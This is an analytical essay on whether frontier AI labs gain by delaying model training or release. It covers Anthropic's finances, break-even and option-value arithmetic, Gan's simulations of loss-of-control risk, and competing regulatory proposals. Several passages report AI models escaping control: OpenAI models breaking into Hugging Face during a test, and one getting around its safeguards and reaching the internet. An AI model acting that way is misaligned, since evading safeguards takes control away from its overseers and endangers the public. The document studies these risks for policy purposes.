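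Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text they process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Customers who pay this way can move work to another model quickly and can move it back. By the end of October, the company's sales were running about a fifth above their third-quarter average. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) called the one-month jump startling but noted the company's warning that growth may slow sharply.

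Costs are much harder to postpone than sales. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $9 billion a month, whether or not the next model is ready. A lab in this position can't save money by slowing down. It can only use the same chips for something else, so what it uses them for matters a great deal.

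Investors are the other group a lab might lose. They valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion six months later, according to Fortune (2026), a rise that depends on future growth. The company offered about 801 million new shares in November, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the final price of $83, the offering raised about $66.5 billion before fees, so each 1% drop in the price would have cost the company about $665 million.

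There is no sign that caution lowered Anthropic's IPO price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that safety measures may slow its progress and revenue growth. Two days before trading began, Anthropic expected between $70 and $78 a share. It got $83, and the shares opened 34% above that. Buyers were also considering the $81 billion, and they might have reacted less favorably if the delay had lost the company its place at the front.

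There is very little evidence on how waiting affects staffing, and it is mixed. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had joined Anthropic that same year because of its reputation for safety, according to the news site The State of AI. A lab that races may lose people like him, but holding back may also drive away people who want to see their work in use, as happened at Google.

### How long a lead lasts

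Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. By 17 November, Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead was equal to about four months of progress at that rate, and it lasted about a week.

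OpenAI had started building its model before that week. Both labs release new models every few months, and each tends to lead just after a release. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.2 by six weeks, it would have missed its week in the lead and then trailed for five weeks. That is a real loss, but the next release can reverse it. A short lead gives a lab little time for safety work, but the lab also loses less by missing it.

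A lab's lead in customers may last longer than its lead on benchmarks. Investment analysts at PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers with Anthropic contracts worth over $1 million a year, and a business that has built its work around one supplier may not switch because that supplier falls behind for a few weeks. If so, waiting is less risky for an established lab than for one that has no customers yet. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic's lead as possibly fleeting, but also described a market with only one winner as unlikely. If several companies can prosper at once, a lab that spends a few months in second place would lose some revenue but could recover.

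### The chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had decided not to launch them publicly. What happened to the two companies afterwards is the best historical evidence of what a lab loses by waiting.

Google had developed a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. Two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to let the public use it, and left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google let small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA from August 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff that a company of its size had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more carefully. They changed their minds within weeks, and Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public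 in March.

By then ChatGPT had about 100 million users, according to one widely quoted estimate, and its name had become the ordinary word for a chatbot. Google's main business was barely affected, and Alphabet's revenue rose from $283 billion in 2022 to $307 billion in 2023. The most measurable loss was of staff. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology, in a deal that brought Shazeer back. OpenAI's lead in chatbots was also not permanent. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) cites this episode as typical of the race.

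Anthropic was a far smaller company with no other business to support it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it in March 2023. It said at the time that it had not wanted to speed up the field. By waiting, it gave up the chance to be the first chatbot most people tried, and it never won that market. Yet by June 2026 investors valued it above OpenAI. PitchBook estimated that businesses accounted for 80% of its sales in mid-2026.

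Anthropic lost one market by delaying for most of a year at about the worst possible moment, but it stayed in the race. That is encouraging for the case for waiting, with two large reservations. Both companies in this comparison survived, and a lab that waited and then ran out of money would not be in it. The wait also achieved little of what Anthropic wanted, since ChatGPT set off the rush anyway. Anthropic does not seem to have kept holding back for long. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of leading early investors and staff to expect that it would release only "second-best" models, and then releasing some of the best.

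### The break-even rule

With rivals held fixed, the rough inequality from the start becomes simple. Waiting pays if

Δp · B + I > D

where B is the lab's own share of the loss from a serious error and D the whole cost of the delay. As before, Δp is the fall in the error's probability and I the value of influence. Rearranging gives the smallest improvement in safety that justifies the wait:

Δp* = (D − I) / B

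Take an invented case. A six-week delay costs a lab $1.5 billion, close to the estimate above, and a serious error would cost it $50 billion. The delay must then lower the chance of the error by 3 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 7%. If the delay also earns influence worth $0.5 billion, 2 points are enough. The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss the lab would bear | Fall needed, no influence | Fall needed, influence worth $0.5 billion |
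|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15 points | 10 points |
| $50 billion | 3 points | 2 points |
| $250 billion | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

The known losses from mistakes belong at the top of this table or above it. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, so a six-week delay costing the same amount would have broken even only if it had been certain to prevent a lawsuit that was otherwise certain to come. For a loss like General Motors' $10 billion on Cruise, the delay would have to lower the probability of the loss by 15 percentage points. No AI lab has yet made a mistake that cost it $50 billion. A lab that judges only by its experience will conclude, correctly on that evidence, that a six-week delay is too expensive.

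Waiting also can't reduce the probability of a serious error below zero. If a lab's leaders put that probability at 2%, no amount of waiting can lower it by 3 percentage points. Leaders this confident will therefore reject the trade whatever the safety team might do with the time, and much of the disagreement over waiting is about how likely the error was to begin with.

A lab can also use the rule to decide how long to wait. Suppose the chance of error starts at 10% and safety staff can halve it every six weeks. The first six weeks remove 5 percentage points, worth $2.5 billion to a lab with $50 billion at stake, and cost $1.5 billion. Another six weeks cost the same but remove only 2.5 points, worth $1.25 billion. The lab should release after a little over seven weeks, when further waiting starts to cost more than it saves.

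In a preliminary paper, Qi derives a similar stopping point for a firm with no rivals. The model improves with each month of development, but by less each time, and the firm prefers money now to money later. The firm releases the model when the percentage improvement in its value over a month falls to the firm's monthly discount rate. If that rate is 1%, the firm should wait another month for a 3% increase in value. Such a firm will wait for commercial reasons alone. But Qi assumes that a better model is always safer, which fits mistakes like Bard's but not the dangers that most advocates of pacing have in mind, which grow with capability.

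### Waiting to find out

Waiting can also help a lab when its staff repair nothing and only learn whether the model is safe. Economists call this the option value of delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) credits the standard account to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In that account, when a step is costly to undo and its result is uncertain, a firm gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

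Suppose that releasing a model will earn a lab $10 billion if the model is sound and cost it $50 billion if it has a hidden fault, and that one model in ten has such a fault. Releasing at once is worth $4 billion on average ($9 billion of expected gain less $5 billion of expected loss). If the lab instead waits six weeks, at the usual cost of $1.5 billion, for a test that finds every fault, it releases only sound models and the average rises to $7.5 billion. If the test finds only half the faults, waiting is worth $5 billion on average, still $1 billion more than releasing at once.

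If the test finds nothing, the lab releases the same model it would have released anyway and is $1.5 billion poorer. Waiting then has no option value, because the lab has learned nothing that would change its decision. To break even, the test must catch 30% of faulty models, which is 3 of the original 10 points, as before. Before agreeing to a delay, a manager should therefore ask which result, six weeks later, would make the lab cancel the release. If nobody can name one, the lab should not spend the money on waiting.

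Option value also depends on how hard the step is to reverse. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it as soon as a fault appears, so it loses less by finding out late. It cannot withdraw a stolen copy, or one it has published for anyone to download. Anthropic's delay to guard against theft fits this reasoning. Even a training run may not be fully reversible. The lab can delete the resulting model, but the model may do harm before then, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Tan also argues that fear of a rival reduces the value of keeping a choice open, because the choice may be worth much less by the time the lab makes it.

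### Danger from the model in use, danger from the next one

Whether delay makes anyone safer depends on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds on a distinction between state hazard and step hazard, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from running a model at whatever level of capability it has already reached. It builds up with each month of use because the model has more chances to do harm. Step hazard is the danger in training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

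A lab that takes 24 months over a climb in capability that could have taken 18 goes through all the same step hazard. It also spends six extra months with dangerous models in use. Slowing down by itself therefore adds to the total danger. What can reverse this is safety research, if the extra months produce knowledge that makes each later model less dangerous. Gan writes the hazard in any month as

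λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the state hazard, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion, so adding 0.69 to S halves them.

A pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Another month of pausing is worthwhile if m · A exceeds w, where m is the knowledge gained in that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for the month. This is another form of the option-value argument. If the lab learns nothing that month, m is zero and the extra month only adds the hazard w.

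Under the formula, pausing early is also better than pausing late. At the beginning, most of the danger lies ahead, so A is large, and the current model is fairly harmless, so w is small. Near the end, a pause keeps a dangerous model in use when very little danger remains ahead. A lab that plans to race now and pause once its models become frightening therefore has the order wrong, unless its research will be much more productive by then.

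### Gan's simulated lab

Gan takes his assumptions about risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The modeled period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The lab's compute doubles every six months. Half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Danger is split evenly between state and step hazard, and three-quarters of it falls in roughly the last three months.

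The 75% is far above most estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. No one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, either. Gan infers a figure of 8.3% from the same example, which supposes that a strict safety regime would lower the 75% to 40%. He treats that regime as a one-year pause at the start. The results depend on those judgments being right.

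He compares six rules that a regulator might impose on such a lab. The table gives their effect in the worst case, where safety research teaches nothing at all:

| Rule | What the lab does | Change in the chance of catastrophe if research teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Keeps 25% of compute for safety and 7.7% for capability; the rest serves customers | up 5.4 points |
| Lag on research models | Uses only models at least 21 months old to do its research | up 16.8 points |
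| Safety floor | Moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone | none |
| One-year pause at the start, with freed compute going either to customers or to safety | Stops capability research, then resumes | down 4.7 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Slows down whenever danger reaches the limit | the lab cannot keep to the ceiling |

The pause (two of the six rules, depending on where the compute goes) reduces danger, which is surprising because a pause without learning ought to add it. The lab's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits, so it moves through the most dangerous levels faster when it resumes. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed, which Gan lists among the limits of his analysis. Even under that assumption, a pause that begins after about the thirteenth month adds danger. The lag does worst because it slows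 the lab most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period resembles a very mild lag, too short to do much harm or good under these assumptions.

When safety research works, the most dependable rules are those that shift compute into it early. Across ten different assumptions about how that research might behave, compute floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves the freed compute into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of the ceiling ranges from raising the chance by 24 points to lowering it by 74, and the effect of the lag ranges from raising it by 12 to lowering it by 36.

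Gan also tests whether a regulator could promise both a low ceiling on hazard and a short delay. He sets the ceiling at about 5% a month for three companies combined, and the longest delay at a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. Even with every chip in the lab working on safety, that takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both limits.

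One policy can keep both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, which now needs only an eighth of its much larger stock of chips, and gives the rest to safety. Even at 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had.

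That trade sounds good for a society, but a company could not survive it. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss looks small only because Gan assumes they all return the day service resumes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, which its computing commitments of $9 billion a month would use up in about 15 months. In Gan's version with the smallest loss, which assumes that research is as productive as he supposes, customers lose only 4.1% over five years, but they still go without service for the first seven and a half months. At its October rate of sales, Anthropic would lose about $50 billion of revenue in that time, and few of those customers would wait.

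The simulation also bears on Amodei's argument that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too primitive to learn from. Gan asks when a one-year pause does the most good. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is still at the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early stops applying to later models, the best time barely changes. If both are true, it is better to wait until about the ninth month, which makes the final chance of catastrophe 27% instead of 30%. Amodei's comparison with studying psychology on bacteria implies both assumptions, so his position is consistent. But even under those assumptions, delaying the pause helps only a little in this model.

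### Where the freed compute goes

A lab that pauses capability research has to do something with the chips. Gan's formula shows how much the choice matters. The six-week figures below apply it to a pause at the very start, on the assumption that the lab afterwards continues exactly as it would have done:

| Use of compute during the pause | Fall in the chance of catastrophe from six weeks | When a further month stops helping |
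|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | about 2 points | month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | about 4 points | month 15.9 |
| Freed research compute goes to safety | about 9 points | month 16.7 |

The lab gains more than four times as much safety from the same six weeks when the chips go to researchers. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning comes from things like watching models in use, so the lab learns something even with no dedicated compute.

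A catastrophe of this kind would wipe out the company. By the break-even rule, a $1.5 billion delay therefore pays for a lab worth $1.25 trillion, as OpenAI was in November, if it lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage points. For leaders who believed the 75% figure, the delay would clearly pay. Suppose instead that they put the risk at 5%, that their lab accounts for a third of it, and that two other labs carry on as before. A six-week delay would then lower the risk by about 0.4 points if the compute went to safety, which is well above break-even. If the compute went to customers, the risk would fall by about 0.1 points, which is slightly too little. So if rivals don't change their behavior, a short delay can make financial sense even for leaders with quite modest fears of catastrophe, but the accidents that labs have actually had would not justify it financially.

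This comparison leaves out the revenue from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and estimates that paying customers account for no more than 27% to 38% of its compute spending. Even at the top of that range, moving ten percentage points of compute from research to customers would raise serving capacity by about a quarter. If all the added capacity sold at current prices, it would bring in about $2.4 billion over six weeks, more than the estimated cost of the delay. Prices would probably fall, and some chips suited to training are less suited to serving customers, but the net cost of a short delay could still be close to zero.

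That second paper covers the reverse problem of where the compute for extra safety research should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately but delays no models. Taking it from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety staff more time before each one arrives and so removes about 25% more danger per unit of compute than taking it from customers. Even halving capability research, however, delays the end of the 18 months by only about four months.

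Whether a lab loses less by taking compute from capability research or from customers depends on what happens to the research chips once capability research is finished. If they can all go straight to serving customers, finishing early is valuable and it is better to leave research alone. Gan calculates that if customers will end up with less than 63.5% of compute, the lab should take some from capability research too. Taking it from research also becomes the better choice if research starts with more than about 64% of the lab's compute, because a cut then causes less delay. Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, so, going by its accounts, it would lose less by taking compute from capability research.

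The amounts are smaller than in the year of no service. If customers give up about two months' worth of service in total, most of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts from a lower estimate. This delays no capability, and a lab could do it without giving up any of its lead. The resulting risk is within a percentage point of the risk under the best rule Gan tested that also slows research.

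In both papers a regulator makes the choice and the lab obeys. Gan counts the service that customers lose but not the lost profit, and the lab has no aims of its own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that, given its aims, the company would cut capability research last. Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone. It presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this will put the cost of six weeks without capability research well above $1.5 billion, however much it could earn by selling the compute.

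## Can a cautious lab shape the rules that others must follow?

The break-even examples assumed a lab's influence was worth $0.5 billion, a number invented to show the arithmetic. The real value depends on how holding back gives a lab influence. Lawmakers might copy the cautious lab's practice, so that only its rivals have to change. They might believe its warnings more readily because caution has cost it money. Voluntary limits might satisfy the public enough to prevent a stricter law. Or job candidates, customers and reporters might push other labs to copy it without any law.

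### From company policy to statute

In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one. In July 2025, the European Union built the idea into a code of practice that labs can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. California made frameworks a legal requirement that September with SB 53, and New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) passed similar laws.

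Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its framework, explain how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, and then do what the document says. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, so a lab that already had a framework mostly had to add detail and keep its word. Some clauses passed from company policy into law more easily than others:

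| Clause | In the labs' own frameworks | In the laws and the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Each lab sets its own thresholds | California and the EU code require thresholds, but the lab still sets them |
| Reporting accidents | Rarely covered | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and 2 to 15 days under the EU code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | California asks labs to describe any they use; Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028; the EU code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
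| Stopping | Anthropic's first version promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind | California and New York impose no such duty; EU signatories promise to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required. Legislators went further on audits and accident reports than the labs had gone on their own. But American law did not copy the provision for stopping, which is the part of the template that could actually slow a lab down. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on a version that left out this ban and followed California's text much more closely.

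In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws. He also explains why the company had asked only for transparency until then. When Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, it found that unimportant items could take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite such a policy within months, but a legislature may need years. For this reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

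That is useful testimony, and only a company that had tried to follow such a policy could have given it. But Anthropic gained that experience by writing a framework and working under it, and it kept releasing models throughout. It also gained little competitive advantage from the California law, because its main rivals had their own frameworks by then and the law required little that they weren't already doing. Firms that dislike the template can sometimes decline it, too. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the AI Act, but they can argue for their own way of complying.

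### Does paying for caution make a lab believable?

When a company asks for regulation while racing ahead, critics can reply, as Steven Sinofsky did in July, that it could just stop. If it does slow down, its warnings should be more convincing. Economists call such an action a costly signal, and it works only if an insincere company would lose too much by imitating it.

Both leading labs have now given something up by delaying training. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's delay is weaker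 evidence of caution, since even a careless company might stop after such an incident.

It is hard to judge a lab's sincerity from a delay, because a favourable law can be worth more to the lab than the delay costs. If a six-week delay cost a lab $1.5 billion and the resulting rule would bring it $10 billion, a purely selfish company would wait too. David Sacks's talk of regulatory capture reflects a suspicion of this motive. A lawmaker would learn more about a lab's sincerity from the text of the law it asks for, and some of that text leaked in October 2026.

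Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test the labs and their models. The labs could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also have displaced some state AI laws.

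The two numbers come from SB 53, where they help define the catastrophes a lab must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they limited what the government could stop. Amodei had called the economic damage from the Hugging Face breach minimal, so a model like those involved could have stayed in use unless officials showed that something far worse was about to happen.

The leaked draft drew a hostile reaction, much of it from people who normally take Anthropic's side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI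 safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised changes within four days of the leak, and quoted one description of the advocates as "viscerally angry".

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language because a few offices had asked to see it. It left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to draft. Mowshowitz (2026) still objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill sets the starting point for negotiation, so a weak draft shows what it would settle for. Revealing that early weakens the company's bargaining position, whatever its motive.

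Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for far more, including a power to block training runs. The backlash may have moved him, or his staff may have finished the drafting that Cimino described. If it was the backlash, the advocates had more influence over the lab than the lab had over Congress. The announced training delay did not win everyone over either. The next day, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, in the conservative National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

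### Heading off a stricter law

Firms can also adopt voluntary limits to avoid compulsory ones, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation. The standard economic account is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about industrial pollution by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising politically. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

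Organising is expensive, so firms don't have to offer the public everything that a law would. In simplified form, voluntary limits prevent a law when

B(v) ≥ B(l) − F

where B(v) is the benefit to the public of the voluntary limits, B(l) the benefit of the law they would otherwise get, and F the cost of fighting for it. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public and the fight would cost 30. Limits worth 70 are then enough. If those limits cost the firms 50, while the law and the lobbying against it would cost them 80, the firms will volunteer. They save 30, and the public is no worse off than if it had fought and won.

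If F falls, firms have to offer more. When an accident angers people and brings campaign groups new members, the fight may cost only 10, and the limits must then be worth 90. If F rises above 100, nobody will organise and firms need not offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on toxic emissions and found that companies cut them faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

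The events of September 2026 fit the pattern. Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in session to act on AI, with the midterm elections 51 days away. The companies had an agreement with the president 17 days after Amodei's first essay.

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

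1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that confirms the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and no new regulatory requirements.

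The signatories disagreed about the text's purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both readings because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

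The agreement did not satisfy Congress. Within two weeks, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI was under discussion, and Senate Democrats have since begun preparing a comprehensive bill for the new Congress. But a federal bill needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, a power the 2000 model does not include. An agreement that satisfies the president may therefore hold off federal law for as long as he is in office, even if it falls well short of what the public would fight for.

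The model also assumes that firms can't quietly undo their limits, as with a filter already fitted to a chimney, but a lab can stop paying an auditor once the pressure has passed. All six signatories also avoid the law even if only one has slowed down, so each lab has little reason to be stricter than the rest.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei's theory relies less on legislators. He calls it the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

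Researchers good enough to work at a frontier lab are scarce, so this is a plausible source of pressure, though it is hard for anyone outside the companies to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it mattered to them. Rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care, which would help the practice spread, but the effect might not last if rivals looked more closely.

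The public record partly supports the theory. Safety frameworks did spread from one lab to the others before any law required them. The Accord asks for an outside auditor, a weaker version of the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised to admit, but does not mention employee-like access. No rival seems to have copied the 14-day waiting period, though Anthropic announced it only days ago. The practices that have spread so far take a lab almost no time. A practice that delayed a lab by two months would be much harder to spread this way, because copying it could hurt a rival more than losing a few recruits would.

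Mowshowitz's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic, by racing to build more capable models so that it can lead on safety, encourages others to race on both. If he is right that even the leading safety standard is too low, this competition speeds up AI development without producing adequate precautions.

### The competing proposals

By the end of November, the labs had published quite different ideas about what a common rule should contain. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an AI standards body. Such a body can settle how to test a model, but it can't make a company act on the result without the backing of a law or contract.

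Amodei asks for that law in his second essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its five principles. Labs would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before anyone sells it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank examiners do in banks. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Finally, an agency would stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

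This goes well beyond what Amodei asked for in June, which was a power to block deployment, modelled on aviation regulation. Parekh thinks the blocking powers together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could use them without any imminent danger. Amodei also writes that complying with the law should not protect a lab from being sued, a protection companies often seek in return for regulation.

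OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own principles the same day. They want shared limits on how far the most capable AI may exceed human abilities, and labs would raise these limits only as safeguards are shown to work. As Parekh points out, they specify no enforcer, waiting period or role for government.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher terms in September. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

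| Proposal | Main duty | Who could stop a model | Who would bear the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Four layers of checks | Only the company | Labs without outside auditors or an independent board |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Periodic outside evaluation | The government, if a very large harm is imminent | No lab in particular; states would lose some of their laws |
| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessment, testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit | A government agency, during training or before release | Labs with weak safeguards, and those that rely most on AI for research |
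| OpenAI's principles | Stay within shared capability limits | No one named | The lab that reaches a limit first, if it complies |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Stop advanced development | The government | Every frontier lab and its chip suppliers |

The details of a rule determine which companies it burdens most. An independent board committee is a weak check at a company where one shareholder controls the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that labs use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds, which reward a lab for making its models safer. Thresholds would also hurt Nvidia less, as Parekh notes, because a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips.

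Anthropic's waiting period applies to a model that "advances the frontier". If a law used the same words, only the leading lab would have to wait, and a lab in second place could use its new model for research immediately. Anthropic had the top-scoring model in November, so its proposing this is some evidence that it is sincere. But the sacrifice is small, since a leader could absorb a 14-day delay.

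The harsher bill also helps the moderate ones, because an agency that can block a training run looks like a compromise next to a ban. A lab that helped design the agency would be in a good position if Congress wanted one. Reason reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is much closer to Amodei's speed limit than the original bill was, but there is no evidence that Amodei's essays led to it.

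### Money and the fight over state laws

Labs can influence legislators more directly by spending money on elections and lobbying. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend without limit, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it wants one light national rule in place of many state ones. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Ordinary lobbying is cheaper. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in Washington, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

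These sums are far smaller than the cost of a delay. Anthropic's gift was about a seventy-fifth of the $1.5 billion that a six-week delay might cost. A lab that wanted only influence would donate and lobby as much as it could long before it postponed a model. So influence can strengthen the case for a delay when a lab already has other reasons for one, but it would be an odd reason on its own.

It is less certain whether the money works. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and according to Parekh, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in states from Texas to Ohio. The committees on both sides had backed members of both parties, so the result doesn't show which side's spending was effective.

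Much of the spending concerned federal override, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban because it would have blocked state rules without setting a federal one. Trump signed an executive order that December to curb state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them, and states kept legislating.

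Later proposals, including the Senate draft that Stan described, offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

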